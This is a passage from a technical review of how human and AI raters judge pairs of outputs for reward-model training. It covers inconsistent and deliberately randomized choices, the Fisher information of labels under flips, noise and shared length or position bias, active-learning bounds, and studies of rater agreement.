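The second round identifies the camps clearly, since chance would move a count of 50 by only about 5 in either direction. But it cannot distinguish indifferent raters from guessers. To do that, the developer needs to test raters on pairs with known answers, where indifferent raters do well and guessers do not, or give raters a chance to look again.

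Comparisons with known answers can also help test the preference models. If every plausible ranking puts A above B, perhaps because B is A with an added error, a rater who draws one of those rankings at random will never choose B. Choosing B is therefore evidence of a mistake. But passing such checks does not prove that a rater sees fine differences, because the known answers are usually obvious.

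When several raters judge each pair, a developer can detect camps with different preferences even if no rater sees the same pair twice, provided the developer records who gave each label and the same raters judge many pairs. A rater in a camp that values brevity will tend to choose the shorter output each time.

Repeating a question can make a rater's preference look firmer than it is. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, and one who always clicks on the left will seem to have a firm preference if the layout stays the same. The second session in the data that Carbone and Hey used reversed left and right and changed the order of the questions, so it provides a better check than an exact repeat would.

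### People who switch on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries that paid tokens worth 5 cents each. In one part, each of ten pairs came up three times with other questions in between, and nobody told the students about the repeats. In a later part, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. Only one randomly selected round from these two parts counted for payment, so the students could not combine winnings from several rounds.

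When the repeats were spaced out, 90 percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71 percent when the repeats were back to back. Nearly all the changes came on pairs that the researchers had classed as hard, such as an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against equal chances of 32, 45, 45 and 56. This is a lottery version of a trade-off pair, since one option pays more on average and the other is safer. On each hard pair, between 33 and 51 percent of students changed their answer.

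Many of the students seem to have varied their answers on purpose. When offered a computerized coin toss at a cost of one token, 29 percent accepted at least once. The researchers also asked people why they had varied their back-to-back answers. Two coders agreed on how to classify the replies of 52 switchers. Of these, 79 percent said they had switched deliberately, most often to hedge or diversify, 12 percent said they had changed their minds, and none described switching as a mistake.

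This points to a third explanation, deliberate randomization, in which the person prefers a mixture of the two options to either one alone. Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that it was the main cause of the switching they observed, because a person's mood and information should hardly change between consecutive questions. They acknowledged that this conclusion depends on how the other models work, since random utility can also explain back-to-back changes if utility is redrawn for every answer.

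Alós-Ferrer and colleagues dispute this interpretation of the spaced repeats. They note that the options in the hard pairs differed in expected value by at most 7.25 tokens, compared with at least 15 in the easy pairs. The hard pairs may therefore just have been close in value, and a Fechner model would predict more switching in close pairs. In their own experiment, 103 participants in Zurich judged each of 37 lottery pairs four times, and many of the pairs were of intermediate difficulty. Choices became less consistent as the estimated values of the options got closer.

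The Zurich participants could also choose how often each lottery should be drawn, from never to always in steps of a quarter. If people had been switching to get their preferred mixture, those proportions should have matched their repeated choices, but the researchers rejected that hypothesis. In another of their experiments, 221 participants were offered a coin toss that cost money and accepted it only 4.5 percent of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that some people like to randomize when the opportunity is obvious, as it was in the back-to-back questions.

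Closeness in value does not fully explain the switching in the Los Angeles data, though. One pair offered a certain 98 tokens or a certain 103, and no student switched between them across the spaced repeats. The example with 10 or 90 tokens had a similar difference in expected value, 5.5 tokens, and 45 percent switched. The comparison is not exact, because aversion to risk may have made the true gap in that pair smaller. But it suggests that people can reliably detect a small difference when the options are otherwise alike, and struggle when they must weigh one merit against another. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study models that account for how different the two options are, so that, in effect, the noise scale s can be small for a near-duplicate pair and large for a trade-off pair.

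Two other experiments disagree about how much switching is deliberate. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) repeated the Los Angeles design with new lotteries and 109 students in Rome. The switching rate on hard pairs was 38.4 percent when repeats were spaced and 27.1 percent when they were back to back. Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop to inattention and most of the remaining switching to strategy. However, students had more chances to switch in the spaced part, where each pair appeared four times instead of three. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to distinguish three explanations for why people mix options, and found that stochastic choice accounted for far more cases than either incomplete preferences or a taste for mixtures.

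Hedging may also matter less for AI training than for lotteries, because a rater comparing two chatbot responses usually has nothing to hedge, unlike a student who will be paid according to one of several answers.

### Letting people correct themselves

Whether a changed answer was a mistake depends partly on what the person thinks of it afterwards. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) defines a mistake as a choice that breaks a rule the person wants to follow and that the person would not stand by after seeing the conflict.

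They tested this with 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students. The participants first decided whether they wanted various rules to make choices on their behalf. One rule was consistency, which means that someone who picks one lottery over another will always do so. Another was transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. On average, about 85 percent of participants accepted each rule. They then chose between lotteries that were likely to lead them to break the rules. Finally, the researchers showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

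| Response to a conflict | All six rules (468 conflicts) | Consistency only (52 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 79% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 0% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 13% |
| Other changes | 3% | 8% |

Despite their apparent conflict, the consistency results and the Los Angeles students' deliberate switching are compatible if some people want to vary their choices and others do so by accident. The consistency results cover only people who had already said that they wanted to be consistent and who saw their two answers side by side. Nielsen and Rehbeck also note that their experiment could not identify indifference or a preference for randomizing.

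Some of the corrections may also have been a response to being shown a conflict. To check this, the researchers included unreasonable opposites of the rules, such as always choosing C over A after preferring A to B and B to C. Few people accepted these, and those who did changed their choices to match them in 20 percent of conflicts, compared with 47 percent for the sensible rules. But in an online follow-up with 500 people, which tested one of the more complex rules, participants changed their choices to match the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, the same rate as for its opposite. A developer who asks online raters to review their labels could therefore mistake compliance for a considered correction.

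Revision is also less informative about near ties than about clear errors. A rater who picked A on Monday and B on Friday can become consistent by settling on either. That would show the rater regards the inconsistency as a mistake, but if the outputs are nearly equal, it gives the developer little reason to think the final choice is better than the other.

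## Which kinds of error make near ties uninformative

Even if raters revise their answers, their votes may not show which of two nearly equal outputs is better. The votes may still show how close the outputs are, but that depends on the kind of error raters make.

Suppose that A wins with probability q after we count every source of error. One label then carries

I(Δ) = (dq/dΔ)² / [q(1 − q)]

of Fisher information about the reward gap. The numerator reflects how fast A's share of the vote changes with the gap, and the denominator is the chance variation in a single vote. With no error beyond the Bradley-Terry model's own randomness, the formula reduces to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.045 at a gap of 3. The formula applies to changing preferences and mistakes alike.

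### Random flips

If raters reverse labels at a constant rate ε, the information becomes

I(Δ) = (1 − 2ε)² [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)]

| Reward gap Δ | Information with no flips | Information with 10% flips | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.115 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 76% |

Flipping labels at a constant rate makes every label less informative, but lopsided pairs lose a larger share of their information than close ones. Without flips, a label at a tie carries about 5.5 times as much information as one at a gap of 3. With 10 percent flips, it carries about 15 times as much. A constant flip rate therefore cannot explain why close pairs would be a poor choice.

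At a gap of 3, the rare votes for B show how large the gap is. Out of 1,000 votes, B would get about 47 without flips and about 138 with them, 95 of which are reversed votes for A. At a tie, votes already vary as much as they can, so flips only make A's share less sensitive to the gap.

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) combines AI labels with human ones and discounts noisy labels with a simpler formula. It counts a label with flip rate ε as (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one, or 64 percent at a flip rate of 10 percent. This is exact at a tie but overstates a label's information at a gap of 3, where the same label keeps only 24 percent.

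Flips also lower the best gap for estimating a single weight. If 10 percent of labels flip, the best gap falls from 2.4 to about 1.8, where A would win 86 percent of the time without flips.

A developer who ignores a 10 percent flip rate will underestimate large gaps most. A gap of 3 will look like 1.8 and a gap of 0.1 like 0.08, but the order of the outputs stays the same. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the flip rate along with the reward, and notes that this works only for rates below 50 percent. Above that, raters who usually reverse their labels look the same as raters with the opposite preferences.

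Individual flips are hard to find in close pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which describes a method that gives suspicious labels less weight, concludes that no method can undo flips on close calls. At a tie, a vote for either output has the same 10 percent chance of being a flip. At a gap of 3 in A's favor, about 69 percent of the votes for B are flips, so a developer who knows roughly how large the gap is has good reason to distrust them. But the developer can estimate the gap from the overall vote without identifying individual flips.

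### Searching for the closest match

Some tasks lead a developer towards near ties. Suppose a developer wants to place a new answer in a list of 1,000 answers ranked from worst to best. With a perfect rater, binary search takes about ten comparisons. The developer compares the new answer with the middle one, discards the half of the list where it cannot belong, and repeats.

If the rater is wrong 10 percent of the time, the developer can't safely discard half the list, so they keep a probability for each position. If the rater prefers the new answer to the middle one, the probability that it belongs in the upper half rises from 50 to 90 percent. The developer next compares it with the answer 72 percent of the way up the list, because the new answer is now equally likely to belong above or below that point.

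*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives a 1974 formula for a version of this search. For a 10 percent error rate and a 95 percent chance of success, the formula gives an average of about 33 comparisons. The developer gives each outcome of a comparison a 50 percent chance, but the rater still answers correctly 90 percent of the time. The search therefore stays efficient even for the closest matches when the error rate is constant.

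Gretta and Price point out that in many applications errors become more common near the target. One example is finding the dose that kills half a population, since doses just above and below it have almost the same effect. In such cases they look for a position where the probability is within a chosen tolerance of the target. For 1,000 positions and a target of 50 percent, the main term of their bound is about 345 comparisons for a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 1,380 for 5 points.

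Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, show how much this matters for active learning. In their simplest problem, items lie along a line, and one of two labels becomes more likely than the other at an unknown boundary. Near the boundary, the probability of the more likely label exceeds 50 percent by an amount proportional to

(distance from the boundary)^(κ − 1)

If κ is 1, labels are equally reliable at any gap, as when labels are flipped at a constant rate. If κ is 2, reliability falls linearly to 50 percent as the gap shrinks to zero. The Bradley-Terry model behaves this way, because A's share exceeds 50 percent by about Δ/4 when the gap is small. If κ is larger than 2, the reliability curve is flat at the boundary.

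Castro and Nowak compare active learning with passive learning, which spreads labels evenly along the line. They measure excess error, which is how much more often the learned rule is wrong than the best possible rule. The table uses their rates, ignoring constant factors, to show how much excess error would fall if the developer collected 1,000 times as many labels.

| κ | Reduction with active learning | Reduction with passive learning |
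|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exponential in the number of labels | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |
| 3 | 178-fold | 63-fold |
| Very large | 32-fold | 32-fold |

Active learning keeps a large advantage under ordinary Bradley-Terry noise, even though labels near the boundary are nearly random. It loses that advantage only when the preference-probability curve is so flat that labels give the search almost no guidance. These results are worst-case rates for large numbers of labels, so they don't show how much a developer would gain from a particular batch.

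Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, found a similar pattern for pairwise comparisons. They studied searches for the best setting of several parameters that rely on comparing two settings at a time, as when an optician asks which of two lenses is better. If the reliability of the answers doesn't depend on the gap between the options, the remaining loss can shrink almost exponentially with the number of comparisons. Halving the loss takes about four times as many comparisons under Thurstone's model, where κ is 2, and about 16 times as many if κ is 3.

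According to *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021), an active learner can use fewer labels by quickly leaving regions where the answer is clear. It should also stop requesting labels in regions where two labels are almost equally good, but it cannot effectively identify those regions when items are spread fairly evenly.

### Noise that rises on close pairs

Near ties lose their advantage if raters' judgements become noisier as the gap between the options shrinks. This added noise is different from a higher error rate on close pairs, which occurs in the Bradley-Terry model even with a constant noise scale.

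Papers on label noise do not always separate the two kinds of error. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, and tests its method with labels that are more likely to be wrong when the strengths are similar. It describes this as more realistic than flipping labels at a uniform rate. But its formula uses the same noise scale for every comparison, so the extra errors come only from the smaller differences in strength.

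Raising the noise scale equally for all pairs cannot make a tie less informative than a wider gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that doubling the noise scale has the same effect on choices as halving every reward difference, so a rater who was right 90 percent of the time on a pair would now be right 75 percent of the time. Doubling the scale from 1 to 2 cuts the information at a tie to a quarter, but at a gap of 3 the information falls only from 0.045 to 0.037. The tie is then 1.7 times as informative as the gap of 3, down from 5.5 times. At a gap of 5, the added noise increases the information from 0.007 to 0.018, because raters no longer choose the same option almost every time.

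Flips and blur that look the same on easy pairs can reduce a label's information by different amounts at a tie. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) models both kinds of rater. At a gap of 3, a rater with a 10 percent flip rate and one with a noise scale of 1.64 both pick the better output 86 percent of the time. At a tie, the information in a label is 0.16 for the first rater and 0.093 for the second.

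The outcome changes if the noise scale s is higher for ties than for wider gaps. The information at a tie is 1/(4s²). Suppose that s stays at 1 for the wider pair. The tie becomes less informative once its noise scale exceeds these values:

| Wider pair | Information from the wider pair | Noise scale at which a tie is equally informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1 | 0.197 | 1.13 |
| Gap of 2 | 0.105 | 1.54 |
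| Gap of 3 | 0.045 | 2.35 |

Raising the noise scale by just 13 percent removes the tie's advantage over a gap of 1, but that advantage was small, and the tie is still informative. Reducing the tie's information to a tenth of its original value would take a noise scale of about 3.2.

Small changes in the noise scale are also hard to detect near ties. At a known gap of 0.2, A wins 55.0 percent of votes if the noise scale is 1 and 54.4 percent if it is 1.13. A developer would need about 30,000 labels for that difference to equal two standard errors. Raters would disagree almost as much under either noise scale, so disagreement near ties is weak evidence about which pairs to label.

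Castro and Nowak's rates also depend on how the noise scale behaves very close to a tie. If the scale rises and then levels off, κ remains 2 and each label gives less information by a fixed factor. If the scale keeps rising in proportion to 1/Δ, the better output's probability of winning becomes σ(Δ²), κ becomes 3, and a label at an exact tie gives no information. At a gap of 0.1, a majority vote would then need about 108,000 labels to pick the better output 95 percent of the time, compared with about 1,080 under the ordinary model.

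A perception threshold has a similar effect. If a rater can't perceive gaps below 0.5, their votes split evenly whether the gap is 0, 0.1 or 0.4, so a label has zero Fisher information about the gap within that range. An even split over many votes still rules out a gap above 0.5, but Fisher information doesn't capture this because it measures only sensitivity to small changes in the gap.

A group of raters can detect smaller gaps than most of its members can. If raters' thresholds for noticing a gap are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 10 percent of them notice a gap of 0.1 and vote for the better output. The other 90 percent guess, so the better output gets about 55 percent of the votes. Close pairs are then informative, but only because some raters can see very small differences.

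### Noise that rises with the difference between outputs

One pair can be much harder to judge than another with the same small gap in value. He and Natenzon recount an example in which a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell makes the bicycle slightly more valuable, but the child still cannot choose. The same small difference is enough for the child to immediately prefer the bicycle with the bell to an identical one without it.

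Their model divides the difference in value by a measure of how different the options are, which serves as the noise scale. They cite a 1969 experiment in which Michigan prison inmates tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. For the same difference in area, the inmates were right 85 percent of the time when the shapes were similar and 67 percent of the time when they were less alike. On a logistic curve, that corresponds to a noise scale about 2.4 times as large for the less similar shapes.

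Another experiment they cite had 21 Caltech students choose between lotteries. For each student, the researchers set up a risky lottery and a safer one that the student liked about equally, then added a third that was clearly better than the safer one. Students chose the third lottery over the safer one 95 percent of the time, but over the risky one only 78 percent. If the first two lotteries really were equal in value, the noise scale was about 2.3 times as high in the harder comparison, the one with the risky lottery.

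Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, measure the difficulty of a comparison by dividing the difference in total value by the sum of the absolute differences in each feature, weighted by importance. A ratio of 1 means that one option is at least as good on every feature. A ratio near 0 means that large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel.

Each pair below has a reward gap of 0.1, and thoroughness and brevity each have a weight of 1. For illustration, the last column assumes a winning probability of σ(3 × ratio).

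| A's lead on thoroughness | A's lead on brevity | Ratio | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.33 | 73% |
| +2.05 | −1.95 | 0.025 | 52% |

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, A would win 52.5 percent of the time in every row.

Shubatt and Yang tested their measure on choices between options with several features. The experimenters had fixed the value of each feature, so errors were mistakes rather than differences in taste. Participants were more than four times as likely to make an error at the lowest ratios as at the highest, and also more than four times as likely to change their answer when a question was repeated. Smaller differences in value explain part of this pattern, since they also lower the ratio.

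This matters for trade-off pairs, which had a large advantage over near-duplicate pairs when the noise scale was constant. A known noise scale s divides the information about the weights by s². If s is proportional to the length of z, the list of feature differences, we can write it as k‖z‖, and a label carries

I(w) = p(1 − p) zzᵀ / (k²‖z‖²)

Doubling every feature difference multiplies both zzᵀ and ‖z‖² by four, so the information stays the same.

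In the earlier example, the trade-off pair needed 100 labels and the near-duplicate pair, with differences a twentieth as large, needed 40,000. If the noise scale is proportional to the length of z and equals 1 for the trade-off pair, it is 0.05 for the near-duplicate pair, and 100 labels are enough for either. Shubatt and Yang's ratio also doesn't depend on the overall size of the differences, because doubling them all leaves it unchanged.

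A smaller increase in noise would leave trade-off pairs with much of their advantage. If their noise scale were 2.4 times as high, as in the rectangle experiment, their advantage would fall from 400-fold to about 70-fold. The rectangle figure may not apply to text, but it shows that trade-off pairs can be harder to judge and still give a developer more information about the weights.

Exact proportionality is also unlikely for very similar outputs, because it implies that raters can compare tiny differences with almost perfect precision. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that both nearly identical and very different items are hard to compare. Its model places items and a user's ideal item in the same space, and the user tends to prefer the item closer to that ideal.

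Suppose the ideal item is 1 unit from the midpoint between two items, on the line that joins them. With the researchers' noise parameter set to one third, the user picks the closer item 95 percent of the time if the two items are 2 units apart, but only 70 percent of the time if they are 0.2 or 20 units apart. If real raters behave this way, the best pairs differ by a moderate amount. However, the researchers assumed the shape of this curve and did not measure it.

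### Bias that all raters share

Flips and blurred judgement average out over enough independent votes, but other errors remain. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides labelling errors into those caused by the item, those caused by a rater's stable tendencies and those that vary between sessions. The item "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", for example, can cause errors because it is unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. If all raters misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, adding more raters will not correct the answer.

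A shared bias b pushes all raters towards the same output. If it works against A, then

P(A beats B) = σ(Δ − b)

Suppose output A is better than output B by 0.1, but B is longer, and raters' preference for length gives B an advantage of 0.5. A then wins only 40 percent of individual votes. It wins a majority of 11 votes about 25 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 votes about 2 percent of the time. At a gap of 3, the same bias only reduces A's share of votes from 95 to 92 percent, so collecting more votes still leads to the right answer.

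With 400 votes on the close pair, a developer who ignores the bias will estimate a gap of about −0.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.6 to −0.2. The interval is narrow but excludes the true gap of 0.1. After about 17 votes, the bias contributes more to the mean squared error than chance does. The Fisher information of 0.24 per label does not reveal this problem because it measures information about the gap minus the bias.

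The size of the bias often depends on how much the outputs differ. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a biased AI judge by adding an unwanted component to the reward weights, so the judge's bias on a pair is that component multiplied by the feature differences. A preference for length would not affect a comparison between two near-duplicates of the same length, but it could badly affect a trade-off pair with a long answer and a short one. Near-duplicate pairs therefore have an advantage that calculations based only on random noise would leave out.

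To correct for a shared bias, the developer must estimate it separately from quality. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an AI judge's preference as the human reward difference plus a bias that depends on other features of the pair. It then calculates how much information about the human reward remains once the bias is estimated.

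If all pairs are nearly tied and there is one quality feature and one bias feature, the share of the information that remains is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two feature differences. For example, if the more thorough answer is usually longer and r is 0.9, 81 percent of the information is lost. If r is 1, none remains, and the developer cannot tell whether the judge favors thoroughness or length. Pairs in which the more thorough answer is shorter would separate the two, as would trusted human labels.

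Active learning can make the bias worse. An AI judge may favour longer answers but make errors that cancel out across a representative set of pairs, because the longer answer is better in some pairs and worse in others. Du and colleagues point out that the errors no longer cancel if a selection rule picks mostly one type of pair. A judge that looked well calibrated can therefore bias the reward model once the developer starts choosing pairs.

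On 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena with 17 AI judges, the correction reduced regret by 29 percent compared with an otherwise identical method that ignored the bias when selecting pairs. Regret here measures how far the resulting policy falls short of one based on a separate model of human preferences. Accuracy at predicting human choices hardly changed, from 58.21 to 58.27 percent. The correction needs enough earlier data to learn the bias. In simulations with too little data, it did worse than the method that ignored the bias during selection.

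Because near ties are sensitive to a shared bias, they can help measure it if the developer already knows that the outputs are equally good. A bias of 0.5 towards the longer output raises that output's share of votes from 50 to 62 percent. The same bias would raise its share only from 95 to 97 percent if there were already a gap of 3 in its favour.

| Error | Effect at a tie | Do more labels help? |
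|---|---|---|
| Constant flips at 10% | Information falls from 0.25 to 0.16, but the advantage over wider gaps grows | Yes, but it takes about 1.6 times as many for the same precision |
| Noise scale of 2 on every pair | Information falls to 0.063, still higher than at wider gaps | Yes, but it takes 4 times as many |
| Noise scale of 3 on ties and 1 elsewhere | Information falls to 0.028, lower than at a gap of 3 | Yes, but it takes 9 times as many |
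| Perception threshold shared by all raters | No information about small changes in the gap | Only to show that the gap is below the threshold |
| Noise scale proportional to the difference between outputs | Trade-off pairs lose their advantage over near-duplicate pairs | Yes |
| Shared bias of unknown size | Votes can consistently favour the worse output | No, unless other data reveal the bias |

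## How reliably people judge pairs of close quality

In 2023, Meta tested its Llama 2 reward models on held-out pairs and grouped the results by how much better raters had rated the winner. The models matched raters' choices far less often on close pairs.

| Rater's grade for the winner | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
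| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

These percentages measure how often the model and a rater picked the same response, not how often either was right. A match rate of 54.7 percent could mean that the model always picked the better response and raters picked it 54.7 percent of the time, or that each picked it about 65 percent of the time, independently of the other.

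The groups are also based on the raters' own grades, so a rater who skimmed two very different responses may have marked them "unsure". Meta noted that raters also agreed with each other less on similar responses, and argued that accuracy on distinct responses matters most for improving the chatbot.

### One rater against a panel

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) recruited 94 people online to rate pairs of chatbot responses to 100 prompts. Half the participants read the responses and half heard them in a synthetic voice. They rated each response on a slider from 1 to 100 that didn't show the number, and each response received 8 to 10 ratings in each format.

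The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from consistent differences between responses rather than from raters or chance. It was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio with a single rater, and rose to 0.74 and 0.81 when the ratings of about nine raters were averaged.

In an appendix, they sorted the text prompts into five groups of 20 by how far apart an AI judge, GPT-4o, had scored the two responses. They then resampled the human ratings to see how few raters it would take to reach the full panel's verdict.

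| Gap between GPT-4o's scores | One rater matches the panel's winner | Average number of raters before the winner stops changing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 49% | 3.3 |
| 3–5 | 56% | 3.1 |
| 5–11 | 59% | 2.9 |
| 11–23 | 64% | 3.0 |
| 23–74 | 78% | 2.0 |

Audio showed a similar pattern, with the match rate rising from 52 to 76 percent. On the closest pairs, a single rater therefore predicted the panel's choice about as well as a coin toss would. This comparison is rough because each rater's own scores count towards the panel's winner, which raises the match rate, and a rater who scores both responses equally presumably matches neither, which lowers it.

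The last column shows how many raters it takes to reproduce one particular panel's verdict, and another panel might have chosen differently. It does not show that three raters can find the better of two close responses. When Broukhim and colleagues randomly split each panel in half for 30 of the prompts, the two halves picked the same winner only 54 percent of the time for text and 56 percent for audio.

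Similar scores also don't always mean that people see two responses as equal. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of pairs where both had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale. Some of that consistency would arise by chance, but direct comparison may also pick up differences too small for the scale.

### Experts and readers who disagree

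In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports. Five experts, most of them computer scientists, ranked three reports at a time and usually spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set. The rankings yielded 600 pairs of reports from six systems, with each pair judged by two experts.

The experts agreed on 73.1 percent of comparisons between the two systems that differed most in quality, but on only 55.3 percent of comparisons between the two best. If each pair of systems came up equally often, each figure comes from about 40 comparisons, so chance could explain a good part of the difference.

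The experts could declare ties, and if one declared a tie while the other picked a winner, that counted as disagreement. The researchers report that half credit for such cases would raise agreement across all six systems from 55.0 to 82.9 percent. The exact figure is doubtful, because half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5 percent even if every disagreement involved a tie, but it suggests that ties account for much of the disagreement.

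The experts also valued different things. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether the citations supported the claims. Because of these different priorities, two of these experts can read a pair of good reports carefully and still disagree about which is better.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found even less agreement on short stories. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. They had to choose a winner overall and on five criteria, such as empathy and narrative complexity. On average, two readers agreed 53.9 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was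 0.07.

The researchers attribute this to readers weighting the criteria differently, not to random error. Their best evidence is that one reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80 percent of pairs and another in 37 percent. Each judged 60 pairs, and chance is very unlikely to produce such a large difference over that many, so at least some readers had different tastes.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely matched their choice on at least one criterion, but each reader made these choices at the same time, so a vague overall impression could have shaped all of them. The researchers point to three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. Seven people tossing coins would all agree on about one pair in 60, and they would agree on three or more of the study's pairs about 7 percent of the time. Because no reader judged the same pair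 twice, the study cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from stable tastes and how much from passing moods or mistakes.

An earlier study that used the same criteria reported a reliability of 0.60 for averaged ratings, compared with about 0.27 for the average of five readers here. The stories in that study ranged from human writing on Reddit to the work of weak models, so they differed more in quality. Reliability depends on that range as well as on the raters. In the text ratings that Broukhim and colleagues collected, a single rater's reliability was 0.24. It would have fallen to 0.07 if the responses had been half as spread out in quality, even with raters judging just as carefully.

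### How raters reach a decision

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people read chatbot responses before choosing between them. The text was blurred except where a participant pointed the mouse, so the researchers could follow each person's path through the prompt and the two responses. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

Raters who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. They also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for raters who agreed. This fits the drift diffusion model, in which people take longer to decide between close options and still choose inconsistently. But raters who agreed were more likely to reread in general, often because they took a last look at the response they were about to choose.

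The study did not measure reward gaps, so the hesitation may reflect unclear writing or an unsure reader rather than a close pair. The researchers checked how similar the two responses were in meaning and found no relation to how often people reread them. As with the embedding scores discussed earlier, similarity between two responses is a poor indicator of whether they are close in quality.

People often decided before they finished reading, and they skipped more words in the response they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16). Skipping does not seem to explain why raters disagreed, even though a rater who stops early could miss a small advantage near the end of a response. Raters who disagreed had read about the same share of the words as raters who agreed.

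To score choices as right or wrong, researchers need a standard other than the raters' own votes. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created one by prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). They asked 51 lawyers to compare the outputs and told them to choose a winner even if it felt like a coin toss. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order in 66.9 percent of 1,530 comparisons.

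Slower judgements were somewhat better by this standard. Lawyers followed the intended order 71 percent of the time when they took at least the median time, and 65 percent when they were faster. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice followed it 56 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have made more mistakes, or they may have wanted something other than the thoroughness that the prompts asked for.

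Pooling the lawyers' choices made them much more accurate. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task, and their combined votes put neighbouring levels in the intended order on 88 percent of tasks. If each lawyer had independently chosen the better output 64 percent of the time, a majority of 17 would have been right about 89 percent of the time, so individual errors seem to have mostly averaged out. The lawyers may also have shared a preference for longer outputs, which would have helped them choose the higher-quality output because it was longer in 99.3 percent of comparisons.

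### Length and order effects in people

Yang and colleagues tested the role of length by replacing the weaker output in 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent output, then asking 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again.

| | Excellent against good | Excellent against intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent output wins when it is longer | 64.2% | 74.4% |
| Excellent output wins when it is shorter | 45.0% | 42.8% |
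| Estimated contribution of length | 9.6 points | 15.8 points |

The last row is half the drop in the win rate. This calculation assumes that length helps or hurts the excellent output by the same amount, depending on which output is longer. A fixed shared bias b would shift the votes more on the closer pair, but the estimated shift is smaller there. On the log-odds scale, where b is defined, the estimates are 0.39 for the closer pair and 0.68 for the wider one.

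The outputs in the wider pair also differed more in length. The excellent output was typically twice as long as the intermediate one, but only 1.4 times as long as the good one. The result could therefore reflect a bias that grows with the difference in length and does not depend on the quality gap. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the drops of 4 to 34 points and 15 to 47 points. Some of the effect may not be bias, since a longer legal analysis may contain more that a client needs.

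Order effects in people seem to depend on how the responses are presented. Participants in the study by Broukhim and colleagues saw the responses one after the other and rated the second more favourably. de Langis and colleagues showed them side by side and found no preference for either position. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a difference of 5.1 percentage points in favour of the second response, but notes that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

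None of these three studies reports how the order effect changes with the quality gap. The closest evidence about people comes from *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), in which reviewers chose which of several telescope images looked most like a reference image. They tended to favour the images placed nearest to the reference. This tendency was strongest in the last phase, which often presented very similar images. The researchers speculate that reviewers chose by position when no image seemed a better match. But the phases also differed in other ways, and people may judge text differently from images.

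### Length and order effects in AI judges

The evidence that close pairs are especially sensitive to order is more direct for AI judges. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which position bias was greatest when the quality gap was small. A judge could show this pattern without relying more on position in close pairs, since even a constant bias changes the most verdicts near a tie.

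Developers often handle position bias by showing each pair in both orders or in a random order. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that averaging over orders removes the overall advantage of the first position but leaves the votes less sensitive to quality near a tie. If being shown first adds 2 to a response's log-odds of winning, the judge will pick the first of two equal responses 88 percent of the time. When the order is random, each response wins half the votes, but most of those votes reflect position.

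The information formula from the previous section shows the cost.

| | Information at a tie | Information at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No position preference | 0.250 | 0.045 |
| Position preference of 2, known and with the order recorded | 0.105 | 0.102 |
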